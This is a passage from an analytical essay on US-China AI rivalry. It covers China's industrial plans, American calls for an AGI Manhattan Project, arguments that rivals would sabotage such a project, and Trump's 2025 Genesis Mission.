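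It is harder to show that the plan caused the tariffs. USTR's legal case rested on Chinese conduct, chiefly forced technology transfer and trade secret theft, and American companies had complained about both before 2015. The tariffs also soon extended beyond the industries in the plan. By November they covered nearly half of American imports from China, the South China Morning Post reported. The later rounds were largely a response to China's retaliation. A trade war might well have happened without Made in China 2025, but with tariffs on a different list of goods.

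Most of what Congress did has an even weaker connection to the Chinese plans. The Congressional Research Service lists laws that tightened export controls and the review of foreign investment, restricted some American investment abroad, and subsidised American semiconductors and electric vehicles. All of them came after 2015, and some members of Congress openly worried about the Chinese plans. But the semiconductor subsidies also followed a pandemic chip shortage, and the support for electric vehicles was part of a climate law.

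The 2017 AI plan has a clearer link to the Commerce Department's October 2022 restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. A senior official defended the new rules partly by citing China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. She also cited surveillance and military modernisation.

American officials tended to treat the plans as firmer commitments than they were. The China Project's *Trade war, day 160* (2018) describes the goals of Made in China 2025 as ambitious but non-binding, while American officials took them as a declaration that China would keep using subsidies and protectionism to gain technological power. USTR wrote of a "stated intention of seizing economic dominance" in certain sectors. That was a serious charge, but economic dominance in robots or aircraft falls far short of a strategic monopoly, and officials could make the charge without believing in superintelligence.

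### Beijing drops the name

Chinese official media promoted Made in China 2025 heavily for three years, then abruptly stopped in 2018. Eliot Chen tracked their coverage in *"Made in China 2025" Unmade?* and concluded that they probably stopped in direct response to the rise in trade tensions after March. By late June, when Trump was threatening tariffs on up to $450 billion of Chinese goods, diplomats and Chinese state media sources were telling Reuters that Beijing had begun to play down the plan (Martina, Yao and Chen, 2018, *Facing U.S. blowback, Beijing softens 'Made in China 2025' message*).

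In December the central government removed the name "Made in China 2025" from its guidance to local governments. According to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing no longer requires local governments to work on 'Made in China 2025'*, the new directive made clear that the government had dropped the initiative in name only and would keep pursuing its industrial ambitions. The omission could have signalled a real change, because the 2016 guidance had created a special fund for the initiative and told local authorities to support related projects with money.

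Later evidence supports that judgement. After the import figures for 2018 were in, the South China Morning Post reported that Li Yizhong, a former industry minister, was still promising that China would make 40% of its key components by 2020 and 75% by 2025. The original plan had aimed for 40% and 70%. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* finds that the core objectives continued under other frameworks. Beijing dropped a provocative label from projects it kept funding, whereas the Soviet defence ministries had relabelled old projects to secure money.

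US officials noticed the change of language but were not reassured. Trump's commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, said that China was clearly de-emphasising the plan in response to objections, according to The Daily Star's *Beijing eases back on 'Made in China 2025' amid trade talks*. USTR's November update to the Section 301 report concluded that China had intentionally limited attention to its industrial policies while still targeting the same industries and setting market-share goals, according to a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). Robert Lighthizer, the trade representative, said in a USTR (2018) statement that China "has not fundamentally altered" its unfair practices. USTR also found that Chinese cyber theft had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March, as the trade news site FreightWaves reported in *USTR: China hasn't stopped unfair actions*.

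Bayes' rule helps explain why the quieter language achieved so little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American official puts the chance that Beijing has changed its policy at 20%. A government that had changed course would drop the name with probability 0.9. A government that had not changed course, but faced tariffs on most of its exports to America, would drop it with probability 0.8, since it would give up almost nothing by doing so. The name's disappearance should then raise the official's estimate only from 20% to about 22%. By contrast, Flerov could learn something from American physicists' silence because, as far as he knew, nobody had complained about their papers.

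American policy did not soften either. President Biden kept most of Trump's tariffs and raised some. But this is a poor test of reassurance in general, because China's industrial policy continued, as American officials correctly believed. They might have reacted differently if Beijing had closed the special fund or abandoned the market-share targets as well as the name.

The episode probably made later Chinese assurances less credible, though the evidence for this is indirect. USTR treated the quieter language as concealment, and an official who remembered 2018 would expect Beijing to change its words under pressure but not its plans, and so would discount the next moderate statement, even a sincere one. No American official seems to have rejected a specific Chinese promise about AI on these grounds, and suspicion of Beijing had many other sources. Dropping the name was also not evidence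 of hostile intent, because a government that only wanted to sell more cars and avoid a trade war would have had good reason to do the same.

### AI Plus and the current five-year plan

The Congressional Research Service finds that China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, deepens efforts in Made in China 2025 sectors where the country still has gaps, such as semiconductors, robotics and aerospace. China now makes about 29% of the world's manufactured goods and leads in solar panels, electric vehicles and drones. It still lags in the advanced logic chips used for AI, which makes its goal of self-sufficiency more urgent.

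China's main AI policy is AI Plus, a programme to spread the technology through industry, research and public services. The State Council issued detailed guidance on it in August 2025. Michael Froman, in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, reports official targets for AI to reach 70% of key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. He attributes them to the 14th Five-Year Plan, but that plan ended in 2025, and the figures match the AI Plus guidance's targets for the use of AI agents and devices. In January 2026 the government added a special programme for AI in manufacturing.

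Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often talks with economic officials, gives a Chinese view of the policy in *China's AI Strategy* (2025). He compares the American search for superintelligence to a Daoist quest for immortality, thinks the breakthrough may never come, and expects the American AI boom to end in a crash. Chinese AI, he writes, is more like an experienced craftsman who improves mines, ports, hospitals "and even battlefields" one task at a time.

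Di's essay would only partly reassure Washington. He wants China to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI, using subsidies and diplomatic pressure and accepting losses if necessary. He calls the right attitude a "land-grabbing mentality" and compares the approach to Mao Zedong's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside. A state can therefore reject the race to superintelligence and still compete hard for global influence through AI. Americans who feared losing markets would object to Di's plan, even if those who feared only a strategic monopoly might tolerate it.

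### What Chinese leaders and firms say about AGI

Chinese leaders rarely describe AGI as a national goal. Froman notes that Xi Jinping often frames AI as "application-oriented". In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Tongji University professor Lu Chuanying writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He says the United States concentrates resources on ever more capable models, while China treats general capabilities as infrastructure to build into the whole economy.

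Lu's claim about the documents needs a qualification, because in April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body after its standing committee, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI, and American and Chinese readers may well translate it differently. Lu himself writes of a Chinese "pathway toward AGI", so he is describing a different route to AGI more than a lack of interest in it.

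Some Chinese companies state much bolder aims than their government does. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, told its annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. The following month NBC News ran a report, which Rendall and colleagues cite, under the headline "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". A reader of that headline could easily mistake a company's ambition for a state's. Wu had commercial reasons to say this, since Alibaba sells the computing power needed to pursue superintelligence and was asking investors to accept very large spending on it.

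But American analysts are right that the line between company and state is less clear in China than in the United States. The Congressional Research Service describes government guidance funds, which channel state money to companies, often take a stake or a board seat, and can influence the companies' decisions. It also argues that China's strategy of "indigenous" innovation, in which Chinese firms may acquire foreign technology and later present it as their own, obscures how far the state owns and controls those firms. An American intelligence analyst therefore could not completely ignore a speech by Alibaba's chief executive, though it is weak evidence of state policy. State money or scarce chips going to Alibaba for the purpose Wu described would be much better evidence.

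### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it meant to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, who argues that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from the story because it is an argument for subsidies and against regulation, though some of the people who repeat it surely believe it.

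Chinese spending gives this view some support that does not depend on anyone's sincerity. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to Froman. A government that cared only about reaching superintelligence first would have had better uses for the money already spent on these robots. But this spending does not rule out a quieter superintelligence effort, because China is large enough to pay for both.

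Many Chinese companies also publish their models for anyone to download, which does not fit well with seeking a monopoly. Di overstates this by claiming that they do so uniformly, since Alibaba kept its Qwen3-Max model closed in 2025. Di also claims that the practice keeps American companies from achieving a monopoly. It could end quickly, because a company that releases one model to win customers has not promised to release the next.

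The most serious weakness in the case is that China may be concentrating on applications because it has to. Froman says that China is following its strategy "by choice or by necessity", and American export controls have added to the necessity by limiting China's supply of advanced chips. If a lack of chips explains the strategy, China's present restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with more of them. China could be an opportunistic state in Yarhi-Milo's sense, one that is not seeking a monopoly now but would seize one if it had the chance.

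American officials who favour planning for the worst put more weight on the consequences of being wrong. *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website, collects some of their statements from June 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the "biggest risk" in AI was that China would get ahead. Banks called China America's "biggest adversary". Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that even a six-day lead could matter, because the leading side could use a new model to find and fix weaknesses in its computer systems before its rival exploited them.

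These statements are better evidence of American fear than of Chinese intentions. Mast's argument would apply to any capable rival, including one that had never thought about superintelligence. It also depends on a short lead being worth a lot, which Froman doubts. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, estimated that China was three to six months behind, and Froman asks what the leading country could do in that time to put itself in a categorically different position. Six months might be decisive if AI can rapidly improve itself, but if its benefits depend on factories, training and procurement, the country that adopts it most widely may gain more than the country that invents it.

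China's military plans are a stronger argument for caution. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, reports that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces, which are due to be basically modernised by 2035. He writes that AI could let the stronger side find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces, and that this is becoming "both a possibility and a temptation". He also argues that the United States and China are not caught in a simple security dilemma, because each wants to use AI to change the balance in its own favour. China has said many times that it does not seek an AI arms race, but Qi expects neither side to hold back in military AI.

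Qi's evidence justifies American precautions against Chinese military AI, such as better cyber defences and more secure nuclear forces. It gives much weaker support to the claim that China is attempting to build superintelligence, which would require a concentration of chips and researchers that nobody has publicly shown. Washington itself seems undecided. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that China was close to a decisive lead would be unlikely to do this. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing.

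## The call for an AGI Manhattan Project and the warning that China would sabotage it

Some Americans who expected China to race for superintelligence wanted the US government to start a crash programme first. Their critics replied that such a programme would provoke China to sabotage it. Neither side had much evidence from Beijing for its prediction of what China would do.

### The forecast of a government project

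In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would not have to own the laboratories, and its relationship with them might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also called the project the only sane option, because he did not trust a start-up to guard such a technology or a chief executive to command it.

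The case for urgency depends on how much military advantage a lead in superintelligence would give. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares such a lead to the American advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. A coalition whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead defeated the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground combat, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce a similar mismatch, because billions of automated scientists would get through decades of weapons research in that time. If AI improved itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

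He also expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence, partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The Gulf War is a poor precedent for this because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Why supporters expect China to race or steal

Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and did not claim that China was already racing in 2024. He expected progress in AI to alert Chinese leaders even without a speech from Washington. Once AI systems were doing software engineers' work and companies were planning trillion-dollar data centres, he thought, those leaders would see how much they could lose by falling behind.

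He thought China had a good chance in the AGI race. Its factories could already make adequate AI chips, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. America's main advantage was in algorithms, which he thought could soon give as much advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But the American labs guarded their secrets so poorly that Chinese spies could steal the algorithms or copy a finished model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

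If he is right, American restraint would only shrink America's lead. Aschenbrenner also thinks that a treaty would fail. The arms agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a government that cheated by building a few more would have gained very little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, either side could win by cheating, and both would be too afraid of that to comply. He would rather America build a lead of about two years and spend part of it on making AI safe. Once China could no longer win, America would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence.

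*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) gives more attention to practical obstacles. The investigation behind it drew on former state hackers, constitutional lawyers, data centre executives and export control specialists. It found severe weaknesses that America would have to fix with or without a national project. American data centres rely on important components made in China, many of which an adversary could tamper with. The report also accepts that superintelligence may be impossible to control.

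Supporters of a national project also expect sabotage. Aschenbrenner wrote that states would have a big incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before falling permanently behind, and he wanted the government to help protect American data centres from attack. He concluded that America should guard the project and win quickly, while his critics make much the same prediction but think America should not start the project at all.

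### The commission's recommendation

Five months after the essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made a similar call in its annual report, published on 19 November 2024. An AGI programme was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the recommendation that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that equal or surpass humans in all cognitive domains and "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". AGI in that sense is close to superintelligence, so the definition gave Chinese officials more reason for alarm than the headline alone.

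The commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts to fund leading companies throughout the AI supply chain, according to eWeek's *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI projects a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that determines which orders defence suppliers must fill first.

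A government that used these powers would send a costly signal. It would owe payments for years, and other customers would lose access to the chips and equipment it claimed. But the commission could not sign contracts or issue ratings itself, so it gave up almost nothing by recommending a race. It also gave no detailed plan for investing the money. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the armed forces, so an analyst in Beijing would have had trouble separating strategy from commercial interest in his argument.

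In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the call for an AGI Manhattan Project was gaining influence in American politics but had not yet significantly affected military or industrial policy. Most American politicians still wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's later review of the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls departed from the security response Aschenbrenner had expected. Dubach trusts Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy more than those about politics. A foreign government that had treated the essay as a guide to American policy would have overestimated how tightly Washington meant to control the technology.

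### The reply in Superintelligence Strategy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answered the commission in March 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which rejects three approaches to AI. It argues that leaving companies unregulated would spread dangerous capabilities to terrorists and hostile states. It also argues that a voluntary moratorium would collapse, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and neither side could check the other's secret work. The third approach is a single project that seeks a monopoly on advanced AI, and the paper's main example is the commission's proposal.

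"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a scenario in which Washington uses emergency economic powers to send AI chips to a compound in the American desert. Leading researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, work there on superintelligence, with the stated goal of a strategic monopoly. China can see the compound from space. Its leaders could not accept a superintelligence that was controlled by the United States or had escaped control, so they would try to stop the project while they still could.

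Hendrycks and colleagues think China would have the means to sabotage the project. No current defence could protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or saboteurs could interfere throughout those extra years. China would probably not need missiles, because less visible interference could do enough damage.

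Their diagram of possible outcomes begins with the launch of the project and branches on whether China sabotages it. If China does, the two countries escalate. If it doesn't, one country pulls ahead and begins an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. If the leading country loses control of the recursion, the result is "omnicide", the death of everyone. If it keeps control and builds a superweapon, it crushes the other country. If America leads and keeps control but gets no superweapon, global power shifts little, but Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.

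Only one branch of the diagram gives the project's supporters what they want. But the diagram has no probabilities, and it leaves out some plausible outcomes. China might steal the American model and keep pace. America might also stop after the first sabotage and negotiate. Omitting that outcome is odd, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make governments hold back.

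Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual threat the default because it would arise without any treaty, but they want governments to make it safer. They want each side to know how the other would escalate, so that it does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities and avoid fortifying them, much as the superpowers limited their missile defences under the ABM Treaty. Rivals would also need to learn enough about each other's projects to tell a dangerous one from an ordinary consumer service. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it will gain time and give governments a reason to agree on ways of checking each other.

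### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman had given a similar warning three months earlier, based on what supporters of a race must assume. Supporters must assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, care most about their survival and understand what superintelligence could do. Without both assumptions, America would have little reason to fear that China would get there first. But if both are true, the Chinese government would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the project.

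The first assumption also affects when the attack would come. If the advantage grew gradually, other states could keep up or intervene. A decisive advantage therefore requires a sudden leap in military power, large enough to defeat nuclear retaliation. A rival that expects such a leap has to act before it happens, because it would be helpless afterwards.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war. China might not realise that superintelligence matters, but then it would not be racing and America would not need to either. America might hide the project, but its electricity use, construction, supply chains and recruitment would probably reveal it. Or China might believe it could win, but that would require a race so close that America would have no lead to use for safety work.

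The strict security that Aschenbrenner demands could even make a Chinese attack more likely. If China can steal American research, it can keep up without using force, but America then gains little by racing. If America shuts the spies out, China may decide that force is its only option. Weak security is also dangerous, though, because North Korea or a criminal gang could steal the models too.

The remaining dangers would exist even without a rival. A leap rapid enough to make superintelligence decisive would also leave its builders the least time to learn to control it. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over their own country as over China, and could use that advantage to end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

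Katzke and Futerman then ask whether states could avoid the race, and give each outcome a score. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since 10 is better than 2, but a state that expects its rival to race should race too, since 1 is better than 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

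With these scores, a state needs very little trust in its rival to justify holding back. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This result depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. If that score is s, p must be above 1/(11 − s), so a score of 8 raises the threshold to a third. If racing alone is worth more than 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough. Aschenbrenner, who thinks a clear American lead is the best hope for everyone, would presumably choose a high score. He could therefore agree with Katzke and Futerman on the game theory and still disagree about whether to race, because they expect such different results from winning.

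A state can also race out of fear, even when it knows that racing might be fatal. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, America sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If America considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will go ahead. Evidence that lowered its estimate for China below 10% would reverse the decision.

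Katzke and Futerman present all of this as an internal critique, which starts from the supporters' two assumptions without arguing that either is true. The critique does not apply to someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, but that person also lacks the main reason for a race.

### The stated goal or the capability

The project that Hendrycks and colleagues warn against differs slightly from the one the commission proposed. The commission's quoted words mention a race and AGI, but not a monopoly or a desert compound. The compound is closer to what Aschenbrenner described in his chapter, which ends with "See you in the desert, friends". Hendrycks and colleagues added an openly stated bid for monopoly, which made the programme more threatening than its official description.

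Most of their argument would hold without the stated goal, because the capability would threaten China whatever its builders intended. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that Russia "would not take solace in American assurances" of peaceful use. By the same reasoning, a boast about dominance should add little to the fears of a rival that can already see the capability.

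The gap in capability between the two countries matters most. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to dominate the other, since China was only about six months behind when they wrote. An unsigned commenter under their essay, apparently one of MAIM's authors, accepts that a reliably small gap would give neither side much reason to attack, but adds that a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in power during an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore treat a recursion as the activity most clearly worth stopping, and call "AGI" too vacuous a threshold to be useful. By their standard, the commission's programme would not have justified sabotage just because Congress had funded it as an AGI project.

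The stated goal matters more while the capability is still years away, because a rival has little but plans and speeches to judge by. Katzke and Futerman think advocates of a superintelligence project have already given China and Russia reason to worry. Their example is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who called for democracies to gain "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991". Amodei could not commit the American government to this, so Beijing has the same problem judging his words as Washington has judging Alibaba's.

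Stating the goal could also do harm even if the project failed. In the branch of the diagram where America gets no superweapon, Beijing has lost almost nothing, but it has seen America try to gain power over it. If Washington had described the same spending as medical and industrial research, Beijing would have had much less to condemn.

### What Beijing would have to believe

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the MAIM argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone built superintelligence, which he puts at about 70%. The second is that China would then do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, which he puts at about 60% if the first claim holds. The third is that America would back down rather than risk a world war, which he also puts at about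 60% if the first two hold. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that events follow the MAIM argument.

The same figures, which are one researcher's judgements, imply a 42% chance of effective Chinese sabotage and about a 17% chance that China attacks and America refuses to back down. Delaney also notes that the claims affect one another, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected America to escalate. But if his numbers are roughly right, a very dangerous confrontation is far too likely to ignore.

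The first claim requires Chinese leaders to believe that AI will change the balance of power, not just that it is progressing fast. A spy can tell them what an American laboratory is building, but nobody can report what effect a technology that does not yet exist will have. Delaney thinks that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney add that leaders would need very high confidence in the danger before taking hostile action, especially if their own AI was not far behind.

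Chinese leaders would also have to believe that superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Even *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the argument for MAIM, calls this "a high bar". A government can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, which makes them hard to hack. Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could disable every weapon by other means, and thinks an attempt might leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. If Chinese leaders shared his doubts, they could regard American superintelligence as a serious problem without expecting it to end their power.

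Hendrycks and Khoja reply that China's analysts are probably as alert to these matters as America's, and that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. This is a good argument that China will be ready to attack American AI, but a weaker argument that it will decide to. An agency can prepare an operation without the country's leaders accepting any theory of superintelligence, but those leaders would have to give the order to use it against a nuclear power. Similarly, Stalin had good intelligence on the American bomb long before he treated it as urgent.

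The speed of progress matters too, because China might not notice in time if superintelligence arrived within days. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are for months to years. Delaney also thinks months to years would probably be long enough for China to notice, but a sudden breakthrough could take it by surprise.

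### Attacking a nuclear power

If Beijing did believe all this, it would have to weigh the danger of American superintelligence against the danger of attacking America. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might prefer an uncertain risk of domination later to a risk of nuclear war now.

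Katzke and Futerman accept that a full nuclear war would be as bad for China as defeat in the race. They argue that China might still try a limited cyber or conventional attack, because America would also want to avoid nuclear war. If China thought it could erase the American lead and contain the fighting, it might accept the risk. They cite a war game by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which countries losing the race regularly went to war. However, players in a war game know that it is about superintelligence, and they take for granted a belief about it that real leaders might lack.

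China's reasons to distrust America are easier to defend. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes overthrown governments that challenged its interests. It could promise not to do this to China, but he finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind America once nobody could resist it. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference has the same weakness, and the further ahead America is when it makes the offer, the harder the offer is to believe. But Delaney also points out that crushing China might not be worth it for America, even with a decisive advantage.

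Hendrycks and Khoja dispute the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Because nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, each side must know who attacked it and have weapons that survive. A state that sabotages a dangerous AI project acts before the threat matures, and can set the project back whether or not it is identified. They liken this to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. The Iranian case shows that states do use force against a rival's technology, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, while America has thousands.

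Secrecy also reduces the attacker's risk only if it lasts. Wildeford and Delaney think AI will make cyberattacks harder to trace, which would make China bolder. But if the American government found its largest AI project failing for no clear reason, it would suspect China long before it had proof, and might retaliate on suspicion.

A war over Taiwan could make China more likely to attack American data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Aschenbrenner shares the worry, and compares Taiwan to a Cold War Berlin that held most of the world's uranium. Delaney thinks an attack on the data centres would seem much less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting. China might then attack them as it would other valuable military targets, whatever it believed about superintelligence.

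The attacker might also be Russia. Delaney observes that China can hope to keep up in AI by copying or stealing American models, while Russia has much less chance of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in Russia's position might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models. A US declaration aimed at China could therefore also alarm Russia, which has less to lose from sabotage.

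### Whether the threat would stop the project

Even a believable threat of sabotage might fail to deter, as Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, since either way it ends up without one. If the threat might be a bluff, a determined government could therefore do better by carrying on. The threat deters only if an attack would do more harm than the loss of the project itself, for instance by wasting years of spending or leading to a wider conflict.

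Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a government that refused to stop. It could push that government away from the most dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and make it shift money from research to protection. The rival could begin with mild interference and increase it, showing each time that it was serious. This answer weakens the RAND objection but changes what MAIM achieves, since a slower and safer project might still end in superintelligence. Escalating in steps also requires both governments to keep a series of attacks limited while each believes its survival may be at stake.

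Rehman and colleagues also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that a state that threatens sabotage in response is defending itself. Their reply is reasonable if the project is a bid for dominance, but if the rival has mistaken an ordinary research programme for one, it is coercing a state that had threatened nobody.

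Wildeford and Delaney write that America could instead promise massive retaliation for any attack, harden its data centres and make its progress difficult for rivals to follow. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja would take hardening as ample confirmation of a government's belligerent intentions if it also ignored warnings and refused to negotiate. Yet a government that wanted only to protect its AI from thieves and terrorists would have to build many of the same defences, and might have good reasons not to let a rival inspect them.

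## The Genesis Mission of 2025

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which put the Department of Energy in charge of speeding up scientific research with AI. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, as the commission had done a year earlier when it asked Congress for a different kind of programme, one to build AGI. A foreign official who heard only the comparison might have thought that the desert project in Hendrycks and colleagues' scenario had begun.

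### What Trump ordered

In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump said America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

*Is America Really at War Over AI*, a CAFE commentary published within days, found it telling that Trump compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, which built a bomb, rather than to scientific programmes such as Apollo or the Human Genome Project. The choice is probably less revealing than it looks, because the Department of Energy and its laboratories grew partly out of the Manhattan Project, as Trump noted in the order. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that other officials also compared the mission to Apollo.

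The order's instructions are much narrower than its opening. The department has to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that connects its supercomputers and commercial cloud computing to the government's scientific data. Researchers would use the platform to train AI models for particular sciences. They would also use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to test hypotheses and run experiments in robotic laboratories.

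Trump gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The secretary had 90 days to identify available computers, 120 days to choose the first data and models, and 240 days to review robotic laboratories. He was to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version on at least one challenge within 270 days, by about 21 August 2026.

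The words AGI, superintelligence and China do not appear in the order. The department's stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges* describes more specific targets from February 2026, including halving the time it takes to bring a nuclear power plant into service and deciding up to 100 times faster which projects may connect to the electricity grid. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people paid too much attention to the AI. "It's AI for something," he said, "for science, for engineering."

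The government also depends on private companies for the most advanced AI. In December 2025 the department signed non-binding memorandums with 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. It gives researchers access to those companies' general-purpose models and focuses its own work on data, tools and specialised models.

### The money

By the usual estimate, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year. The same share of today's roughly $31 trillion GDP would be about $125 billion.

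The Genesis Mission has been offered far less than the Manhattan Project's share. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and that companies have promised $2.5 billion, largely in computing time and access to models. If they spent all of it in a single year, it would be 6% of the wartime share. These sums are pledges, and by late November 2026 Congress had passed no money for the mission for the 2027 budget year. The Department of Energy was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for the mission, less than a 250th of the wartime share.

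The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for a new office for AI and quantum technology, but both chambers of Congress refused. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, most of the money would have come from the department's Office of Science. That office's budget would have fallen by $1.1 billion, so the two offices together would have gained only about $0.1 billion.

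The White House proposed much larger cuts elsewhere in science. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to cut the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research, from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. This fits badly with a national mobilisation of science. It is weaker evidence against a bid for monopoly, because a government that cared only about superintelligence might willingly cut funding for other fields, such as biology.

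Trump gave up almost nothing by comparing the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. A budget on that scale would have been a costly signal, but Congress has so far declined to approve one.

### What the department had built by late 2026

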